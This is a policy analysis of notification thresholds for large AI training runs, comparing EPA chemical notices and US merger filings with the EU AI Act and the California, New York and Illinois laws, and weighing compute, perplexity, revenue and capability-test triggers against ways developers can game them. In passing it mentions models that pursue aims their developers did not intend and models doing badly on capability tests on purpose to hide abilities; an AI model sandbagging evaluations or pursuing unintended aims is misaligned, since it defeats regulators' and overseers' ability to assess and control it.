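# Designing notification thresholds for risky AI training runs so that they resist gaming

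## What a notification threshold does, and the systems compared

A notification threshold requires a company to tell a regulator about an activity once it passes a set line. The line can be a quantity, a price, or a fact, such as whether anyone has ever sold a substance. Governments use these thresholds when they want an early look at the few cases that may matter but lack the staff to examine all of them. Under two statutes that Congress passed in 1976, US companies notify the government about new chemicals and large mergers. The European Union now applies a notification threshold to artificial intelligence, based on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model.

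### Training runs and training compute

Each AI model discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model a piece of data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this until it has processed trillions of words. A training run is any computation that produces or substantially changes a model's parameters in this way. Developers usually start with one large pre-training run on broad data, which gives the model its general abilities. They then continue with fine-tuning on narrower data, or with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters based on scores for the model's own attempts.

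Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations behind it, under a stated counting rule. This total is an amount, like the distance a car has driven, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, expands FLOPs as operations per second where it means total operations.

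Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of training data, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's 2022 H100, would finish in 29 days. The same chips would need more than nine months to reach 10^26. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses this relation to help justify measuring compute, because one number captures both the size of the model and the amount of data, and a developer can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission concedes in the same passage that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

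### Why a regulator wants notice before a model exists

Some activities are hard to undo. By the time a factory ships a toxic solvent, workers have already breathed it, and courts struggle to separate two companies that have combined their plants and customer lists. A trained model is at least as hard to take back, because its weights are a file, and theft or an open release can create copies that no one can recover.

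The developer can also use a model internally long before it sells access to anyone. California, New York and Illinois all define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a duty that starts at deployment does not apply during that period.

Developers can give early notice of a large training run because they have to reserve chips and money months ahead. EU legislators relied on this in a recital to the AI Act, which says that providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. But nobody knows before training what the model will be able to do, so an early notice can contain little more than the planned amount of computation and a forecast of the model's capabilities.

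Public estimates are a poor substitute for notices. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. CSIS cites Epoch for about eighteen in May 2026, three of them above 10^26. The number of such models surely did not fall by almost half in a year when developers were training ever larger ones, so the two counts probably use different lists. The three largest came from xAI and OpenAI. None came from Google or Anthropic, more likely because outsiders could not estimate their training compute than because those companies had trained no models that large.

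### Notice, permission and reports after the fact

Notification is a light duty that is easy to confuse with approval, licensing and incident reporting. A company under a notification duty tells the regulator what it plans or has done, and may go ahead, at once or after a waiting period, unless the regulator steps in. Approval is stricter because the company may not start a particular activity until the regulator agrees to it. A licence usually applies to a company or site, covers many activities over a term, and can be withdrawn by the regulator. Under incident reporting, the company reports only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but neither the EU nor any of the three states introduced licensing. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a short guide for developers, lists notifying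 the Commission separately from risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

In practice the labels overlap, so it helps to ask what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the merger rules, the deal may close when the waiting period ends. Since 2016, the chemical rules have required the company to keep waiting. The EU does not require AI developers to wait.

### Chemicals, mergers and large AI models

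Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act covers new chemicals, those not on the inventory kept by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A company that wants to make or import one must send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. The notice covers the chemical's identity, expected volume, uses and likely exposures, along with any safety data the company already has. The duty applies to a new chemical in any quantity, although there are exemptions for small volumes and some other cases. The EPA can extend its review by up to another 90 days. Until 2016, a company could start production if the EPA let the review period lapse. Congress then amended the Act to require an EPA finding on the chemical's risk before production begins, so the procedure now works much like approval. Within 30 days of starting production, the company files a second, shorter notice, and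 the EPA adds the chemical to the inventory.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires both the buyer and the target to file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before closing an acquisition whose value exceeds a threshold. The FTC adjusts this threshold every year, and it is now well over $100 million. For mid-sized deals, the size of the two companies also counts. After filing, the parties usually wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. One of the agencies may issue a second request, a demand for documents and data that typically extends the wait until 30 days after both sides have complied. An agency that objects must persuade a court to stop the merger or get the parties to change the deal, because it cannot forbid the merger itself. If the agencies let the waiting period run out, the parties may close, but the agencies can still sue later.

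The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* of the Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, and to keep monitoring actual compute if the first estimate is below the threshold. The notice must give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it.

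Filing does not trigger a waiting period. A provider that estimates 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations on 1 March and starts training the next day may lawfully be almost two weeks into the run when the two-week filing limit expires, provided it had good reason not to file sooner. After the filing, the model counts as one "with systemic risk", and its provider must assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

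The provider can argue in its notice that the model is an exception, but its obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider does not notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative. Providers have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that these powers include evaluating models, restricting their availability and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

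### The three state laws at 10^26

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, which the Commission is reviewing. All three states count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. They impose the heavier duties only on a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

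California's law applies from early in a training run but does not require the company to tell anyone that the run is under way. According to the text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The quarterly summaries come closest to early warning, but they concern models that already exist.

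New York goes further by requiring a filing before training, at least on paper. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from 1 January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contact people. It lasts two years unless ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes, so a company that trains five models in that time could file once without telling the office about any particular run. This is closer to registration than to notification. New York's other duties, such as the report at release and the 72-hour deadline for incidents, resemble California's.

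The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains nearly the same disclosure rule, which also starts in January 2027. Disclosures must be renewed yearly and go to the state's emergency management agency instead. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, notes that many of the act's obligations begin only in 2028. One of these is an annual outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires.

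Under both disclosure rules, the statement must contain all the information that the agency requires, and New York's office may also make rules for additional reporting. An agency could try to use that authority to ask about planned runs, but a developer might well challenge the demand on the grounds that the statement is otherwise about identity and ownership.

The states' 10^26 figure follows President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, as CSIS notes. That order directed companies to report ongoing and planned training of models above that figure to the federal government, but the states adopted the figure without the reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement, under which companies can give the federal government access to models before release.

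| System | What triggers the duty | Who files | When | Must work wait? | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premanufacture notice (US) | Making or importing a chemical that is not on the EPA's inventory | Manufacturer or importer | At least 90 days before production | Yes, until the EPA reaches a finding | EPA |
| Merger filing (US) | Deal value above a yearly adjusted figure; for mid-sized deals, company size too | Buyer and target | Before closing | Yes, usually 30 days; longer after a second request | FTC and Justice Department |
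| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, actual or foreseen | Provider of the model | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it | No | European Commission |
| New York disclosure statement (from 2027) | Developing, deploying or operating a model above 10^26 operations | Developer with revenue above $500 million | Before the activity; renewal every two years | Only until the statement is on file | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
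| Illinois disclosure statement (from 2027) | Same as New York | Same as New York | Before the activity; renewal every year | Only until the statement is on file | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| California SB 53 | No duty to give notice of training | – | – | – | – |

### Two errors, and five kinds of gaming

A threshold can miss a risky run or catch a harmless one. Governor Gavin Newsom warned of the first error when he vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it covered. The European Commission gives examples of the second. It uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a first sign that a model is general-purpose, but a model that only transcribes speech or only sharpens images can use ten times that much computation. Moving a threshold up or down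 reduces one error and increases the other, so a regulator needs other tools to reduce both. In the EU, a provider above the 10^25 FLOP threshold can try to show that its model does not belong in the category the threshold defines, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

Both errors would exist even if every company behaved well. Gaming means changing the form, size, timing or label of an activity to avoid a duty while keeping the substance. It adds to the misses and makes them less random, because companies that have something to hide, or simply dislike scrutiny, have the strongest reason to game the threshold.

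The simplest way to game a threshold is to stay just below it. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a developer can plan a run of 9.5 × 10^24 and make up the difference with better data or with more computation each time the model answers a question. A developer that accepts a weaker model hasn't gamed the threshold. Another way is to split one activity into parts that each fall below the threshold. Splitting a training run this way is called compute structuring. For example, a developer can do two runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, starting the second from the weights the first produced, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. A buyer can try the same thing by acquiring a company in parts.

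Restructuring changes the legal or organisational form of an activity. One company might license another's technology and hire many of its staff instead of acquiring it, or a developer might place a training run in a separate firm with little revenue. The states count affiliates' revenue, so using an affiliate this way doesn't avoid the threshold, but using a firm that is independent on paper still might. Relabelling changes only the description, such as by calling a new model an update to an old one or a commercial run research.

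In the last kind of gaming, the company crosses the threshold without filing and counts on nobody noticing. In the other four, it can usually argue that no duty applied, and a rule-writer can respond with better definitions. They don't help when a company hides a run it should have reported, so the regulator has to find the run some other way.

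## Choosing what triggers a notice

Whoever writes a notification rule must choose what to measure before setting the threshold. A good measure rises and falls with the risk the regulator cares about. The company can calculate it before the activity starts, an outsider can confirm it, and faking it costs more than filing a notice. No measure in use or proposed meets all four criteria.

| Trigger | What it tracks | When the company knows it | Who can check it | How companies game it |
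|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (chemical not on the EPA's inventory) | Absence of any earlier review | When it settles on the substance | EPA, against its own inventory | Describe the substance so that it matches a listed one |
| Deal value | Size of the deal; loosely, market power | When the parties agree on a price | The agencies, from the contract and the other side's filing | Split the deal or move payment outside the price |
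| Training compute | Scale of training; loosely, capability | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | Cloud provider or auditor, from records of chip use | Stay just below, split the run, or shift work to stages the rule leaves out |
| Development cost | Training compute and the price of chips | Roughly before training | Auditor, from the accounts | Charge low internal prices or book costs elsewhere |
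| Developer's revenue or research spending | The company's resources | From last year's accounts | Auditors and tax authorities | Train in a separate firm or reclassify spending |
| Measured capability | Performance on the tasks in the test | Mostly after training | An evaluator with access to the model | Do badly on the test on purpose |

### Novelty and money

A chemical's newness is a better sign that it is unexamined than that it is dangerous. Many new chemicals are harmless, but nobody has yet reviewed them for the public, and the premanufacture notice gives the EPA a chance to do so. The trigger works because a chemical usually has a fixed identity. Two batches with the same molecular structure are the same substance, so the agency can look it up on a list.

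AI models have no such identity. Every round of fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, so a rule requiring notice of every new model would, if read literally, require a notice for each round. A rule limited to "substantially new" models would depend entirely on how "substantially" is interpreted, which would encourage developers to relabel new models as updates.

Deal value is a poor guide to a merger's harm to competition. Two pharmacies in a small town can merge into a local monopoly for a few million dollars, while a pension fund can buy a hotel chain for billions without affecting competition. But the buyer and seller bargain over the price for reasons unrelated to the filing, and both have to file, so two companies would have to agree to report a false figure. A training run has no second party unless the developer rents its chips from a cloud provider.

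A money trigger for AI would be based on development cost. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that a run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming an Nvidia H100 rents for $1.80 an hour and excluding staff and experiments. A developer that owns its chips, or gets them at a discount from an investor, could report a very different figure for the same run. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 addressed this by pricing computation at average cloud rates, but those rates fall over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a fixed dollar threshold would let through runs twice as large after about two years. Adding a cost trigger to a compute threshold would therefore create accounting disputes and give the regulator little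 extra information.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler set out the early case for training compute in full. They argue that more training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and that models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. All three relationships are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it to the alternatives, mainly because of timing.

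A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, but capability tests need at least a partly trained model. The number of users, another trigger that Heim and Koessler consider, can't be measured until release. A regulator who wants notice before a run starts therefore has few alternatives to compute.

A compute threshold also excludes small developers without a special exemption. A university group can't reach 10^25 FLOP by accident, because someone would have to approve a bill for millions of dollars. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, makes the same point and treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, with a built-in way to update it.

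Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to game. With the same algorithms, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, so avoiding the duty to notify also lowers the risk. By contrast, a developer can lower a benchmark score without making the model weaker. The argument is sound when the algorithms stay the same, but most of the trouble with compute thresholds since 2024 comes from developers changing how they train.

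Heim and Koessler also recommend matching the duty to the quality of the metric. A crude metric should trigger light duties such as notification, and tests of the model itself should determine which safeguards it needs. The EU Act partly departs from this, because crossing its threshold brings much heavier duties along with the notice. That gives developers much more reason to stay below the threshold than a notice alone would.

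### How far compute still tracks capability

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If the counting rules in the California, New York and Illinois laws give the same result, most of a leading developer's current models fall below those laws' threshold. Anthropic could still be a "frontier developer" under the laws, because a single model above 10^26 FLOP is enough to qualify.

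McCandlish gave no figure for any model and no counting method. If he counted only the main pre-training run, the legal total could be much higher, because the states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. "Most" could mean just over half or all but one, and the claim covers only released models. Still, it suggests that Epoch's May 2026 list of models above 10^26 may have included none from Anthropic partly because there were few to find, and not only because public data was lacking.

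Better algorithms are one way to build a strong model with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites older estimates that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take a sixteenth as much after three years, or about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold too. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. The regulator still misses the run, but it can correct for steady progress by lowering the threshold from time to time.

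Lowering the threshold works less well when developers move their effort to a different stage of training. An essay that Epoch AI published in 2025 with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra reinforcement learning that taught it to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, although outsiders don't know whether o1 was built on GPT-4o. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 think for longer.

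The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero is a second case. Its score on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning then used around 1% as much, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. But by 2025, according to the Epoch essay, compute for this kind of reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, so the EU and the three states were right to count it. Still, a simple sum treats all FLOP alike, even though a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add far more capability than a FLOP of pre-training.

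Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, fits this account. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch's analysis of the index, finds that the best models' scores began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. The timing alone doesn't show whether reinforcement learning or other changes caused the speedup.

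Computation used to run a trained model, called inference, also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because it can improve results without adding to training compute under any counting rule. If a model solves a problem in 3% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that must pass a test or a proof that software can check, but hard for a medical diagnosis or a business plan. Models can also use the extra computation for one long chain of reasoning instead of many short attempts.

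Published estimates of how much training compute can be replaced by post-training enhancements or inference are rough. Heim and Koessler cite two 2023 studies in which enhancements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained on 10^26. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that heavy use of inference can make a model trained on 10^24 FLOP match one trained on 10^26, but offers this as an illustration, without measurements. Ansari also finds that the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary arrangements attach duties to training compute but not to inference.

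Using more inference in place of training adds to the cost of every query. This makes it a poor choice for a chatbot that serves hundreds of millions of people, but it works well for someone who needs a few difficult answers, such as a developer using the model for its own research or an attacker looking for one serious software flaw. A training threshold is therefore weakest in some of the cases that worry regulators most.

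Compute can still work as a filter. According to the Epoch essay, the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute, and a filter only needs to find models worth a closer look. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, is less confident. He argues that regulators have implicitly relied on there being only a handful of well-known companies at the frontier, and that many more could get there once scale matters less. If he is right, the threshold will first miss models from companies the regulator has never heard of.

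### Perplexity as a yardstick

The obvious remedy is to measure capability directly. The EU AI Act already does this on paper, since it defines its legal category by "high-impact capabilities" and uses compute only to presume that a model has them. But it is hard to find a capability measure that a company can report early and as a single number.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

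overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures that Pachocki released: a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which is about 50%. A passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* sets out what he wants done with the measure. Developers would agree not to cross a set level, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

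That is a limit on development, but the same number could trigger a notice. Its main advantage is that it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, includes a reaction from a staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, who thinks perplexity is much better than compute for this reason. A developer can also forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones, though a regulator would largely have to trust the forecast until the run was under way.

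Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit because it measures only the pre-trained model and misses the effects of reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report on the reply, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan points out that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity threshold would have caught the weaker model first.

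Kaplan's objection about gaming matters more for a notification rule. A developer can easily change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays as strong. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, and −ln 0 is infinite, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be very capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a developer could also use subtler methods, such as adding training data that worsens the score or training the model to predict several tokens at a time. In those cases it may be unclear whether the developer is gaming the measure or has a good technical reason.

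Even honestly reported figures can't be compared directly, because developers split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. For example, if a model's total loss on a word is 1.5, its average loss per token is 1.5 if the word is one token and 0.75 if it is split into two. A regulator could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together such a set fairly easily.

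*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with lower perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate one, because perplexity also rewards confidence. On a test with two possible answers to each question, suppose one model picks the right answer 90% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of only 0.6, for an average loss of about 0.55. Another is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of about 0.50. The second model has lower perplexity even though it is less accurate.

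The capability that corresponds to a given perplexity threshold would also rise over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, those built on base models of equal perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result may not apply to closed models such as OpenAI's, but if it does, a perplexity trigger would miss about half of recent progress.

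Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because outsiders would probably notice gross cheating and could tighten the standard over time. This depends on a competent third party that can read the training code and data, and retrain the model to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. Auditing a compute threshold requires far less. Some objections weaken when the only consequence is a notice. Kaplan worries that a cap on pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of unintended behaviour. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another worry from Kaplan's reply, that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. Developers that only have to file a form have little reason to do either.

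### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Besides loss, Kaplan would track measures such as the capability of the finished model and how much AI speeds up a company's own AI research. The speed-up belongs to a company more than to any one model, so a trigger could also be based on the company. The Epoch essay suggests that policymakers could regulate at the level of the organisation and so avoid arguing over which computation counts. Such a rule would apply to any developer whose research spending, revenue or total computing power passes a set figure.

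The argument for a trigger based on a company's total spending is that it covers risky work that a rule for individual training runs would miss. A company that develops powerful AI may run hundreds of experiments, distil one model into another (train a small model to imitate a larger one), and use an unreleased system to design the next, and much of this falls outside such a rule. Splitting a run into parts doesn't change the company's total spending. Outside auditors also already check the accounts that the figure comes from, and where the tax system rewards research, companies have a reason to report more of it.

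A size trigger is much weaker on timing. Like New York's disclosure statement, it identifies who might do something risky but not when. The measure of size also matters. Revenue, which all three states use, misses a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing. Research spending catches that laboratory but also catches carmakers and drug companies, unless the rule counts only AI research, in which case a regulator has to decide what qualifies. Better algorithms also remain a problem, because any size test would miss a small team that uses them to build a powerful model cheaply.

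Triggering a notice by a cluster's computing power is a middle option. Executive Order 14110 set a second reporting threshold for large computing clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips at their rated peak. This trigger applies before any particular run and covers inference as well as training. But it also covers data centres that never train a large model, and a developer can avoid it by spreading its chips over several sites or renting them from several providers.

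### Combining triggers

A notification rule is much harder to game if it joins two triggers with "or" rather than "and", because a company then has to evade both triggers instead of only the easier one.

The vetoed California bill covered a new model only if its training used 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. Because it required both, the effective compute threshold would have risen as computation got cheaper, without anyone deciding to raise it. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run would have had to reach about 1.4 × 10^26 to meet both conditions. If the price of computation halves every 2.1 years, the effective threshold two years later is close to 3 × 10^26. The present state laws replaced cost with revenue, which keeps the compute threshold fixed but exempts well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell. In return,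 legislators get a short list of companies that can plainly afford to comply.

The EU presumes that a model is covered if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. It can consider factors such as benchmark results, the size of the model and the number of business users. Designation can therefore reach a strong model that took little compute. However, a developer below the threshold can't be sure it is outside the rule, and the Commission has to learn about the model without a notice. Caputo asks how the AI Office, with its limited staff, would choose which of the many general-purpose models to examine, and expects the compute threshold to decide most cases in practice.

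The weaknesses of the single triggers suggest a layered rule. Every developer would have to report training runs above a compute threshold. A small group of developers, identified by their AI research spending, would also have to report any model that reached a set level on dangerous-capability tests, whatever its compute. Splitting a run wouldn't remove a developer from this group, and a strong model that took little compute would show up in the tests.

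Unlike the other two layers, the capability layer gives developers a reason to skip tests or run them carelessly, because they have to report bad results. The rule would therefore have to require tests at fixed points in training and specify how hard the developer must try to bring out the model's abilities. The regulator would also need staff who can tell whether the developer tried that hard.

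## Setting the number and keeping it current

A layered rule still needs a number for its compute threshold, and any number starts to become outdated as soon as legislators set it. Developers train larger models every year, so more of them exceed a fixed threshold. Developers also find ways to get the same ability from less compute, so capable models start to appear below it.

Growth in training compute is a reason to raise the threshold, while algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute behind a typical model has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. A regulator that wanted a steady number of notices would have to raise its threshold at about that pace. Algorithmic progress, at the older estimate of one doubling every nine months, comes to a factor of 2.5 a year, so a regulator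 that wanted to catch every model above a certain ability would have to cut its threshold by 60% a year. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold after one year would be about 4.5 × 10^25 under the first policy and 4 × 10^24 under the second.

The right correction depends on what regulators are worried about. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is no less dangerous because it took little compute to train, which argues for a falling threshold. If regulators mainly want to study new capabilities, the threshold can rise with the largest models. The EU and California both define their category by the frontier, which moves, but set a fixed threshold. The AI Act describes high-impact capabilities as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and California's law aims at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

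### How many models will cross the threshold

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They began with the total computation available for AI, which is easier to project than individual models because chips and money limit it. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, while a separate forecast based on chip supply implied growth of 3.4-fold a year. They gave the chip forecast three times as much weight, for a combined estimate of 4.1-fold a year.

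They then assumed that 40% of this computation would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for users. To divide the training share among models, they used a pattern in the older data, where models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run took about 90% of all training compute and models in the next factor of ten took about 9%. The simulation drew models of each size until it had used up that size's share. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with different growth rates and different assumptions about how much of the total the largest run would take. The last assumption matters a great deal, because a year's training compute has room for only two runs of the largest size if each takes half of it, but twenty if each takes a twentieth.

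The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, running total at year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP, running total at year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

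A regulator's caseload could be higher or lower than these figures. Kumar and Manning point out that EU law doesn't cover models available only outside the EU, such as in China, and may not cover image and video generators. But companies that modify someone else's model could add to the caseload. The database also leaves out models that aren't popular, expensive, highly cited or record-breaking, so the medians are probably too low, though less so near the frontier.

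Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023. This is weak support, because they had fitted their model to data from those same years. The 2024 check is a little better. Their model gave 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch had found 24, although the forecasters had supplied the size of that year's largest AI model themselves. Epoch's counts of about 30 in April 2025 and 33 in June were roughly on course for 45 by December.

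The forecast for 10^26 looks too high. Epoch counted two models at that level in April 2025 and three in May 2026, when the forecast implied between 7 and 24. Epoch's 2026 list may be incomplete, since it is also shorter than the 2025 list at 10^25, but McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's models suggests that part of the shortfall is real. The forecast relies on patterns that end in 2023, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning for improvement. Many models are still approaching the EU's threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross it within months.

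### A threshold tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning instead propose defining the threshold relative to the largest model so far. For example, a regulator could look up the largest existing training run every three months and, for the next three months, apply its rule to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. The forecast number of models covered then stays at 14 to 16 a year, whereas the fixed 10^25 threshold would cover about 48 new models in 2028 alone.

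A threshold that rises with compute keeps the caseload steady but doesn't correct for better algorithms. If it rises 4.5-fold a year while algorithms improve 2.5-fold, the models just below it become as capable each year as if they had used about eleven times more compute. After two years, a developer could train something far beyond today's best models without telling anyone. Kumar and Manning say the choice of threshold depends on whether the risk comes from absolute compute or from compute relative to the frontier.

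A relative threshold also lets one company raise it for everyone. Suppose the largest run so far used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10^25. If one developer then completes a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26, and its rivals no longer have to report new runs between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. No developer would train a model that size just to avoid reporting, since it would cost about $700 million at Heim and Koessler's rates, but overstating the size of a run would cost much less. The regulator would have to verify the largest run before using it, and many developers don't publish their figures. A fixed ceiling on the threshold would limit the damage from a wrong figure.

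### What happened when the US raised its merger threshold

AI thresholds are too new to show what companies do when a government moves one, so the merger threshold provides better evidence. Congress set it at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for 24 years, while consumer prices roughly tripled. The threshold therefore covered smaller and smaller deals in real terms, though nobody had decided that it should. In fiscal year 2000 companies reported 4,926 transactions. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million from February 2001, which roughly restored its original value after inflation.

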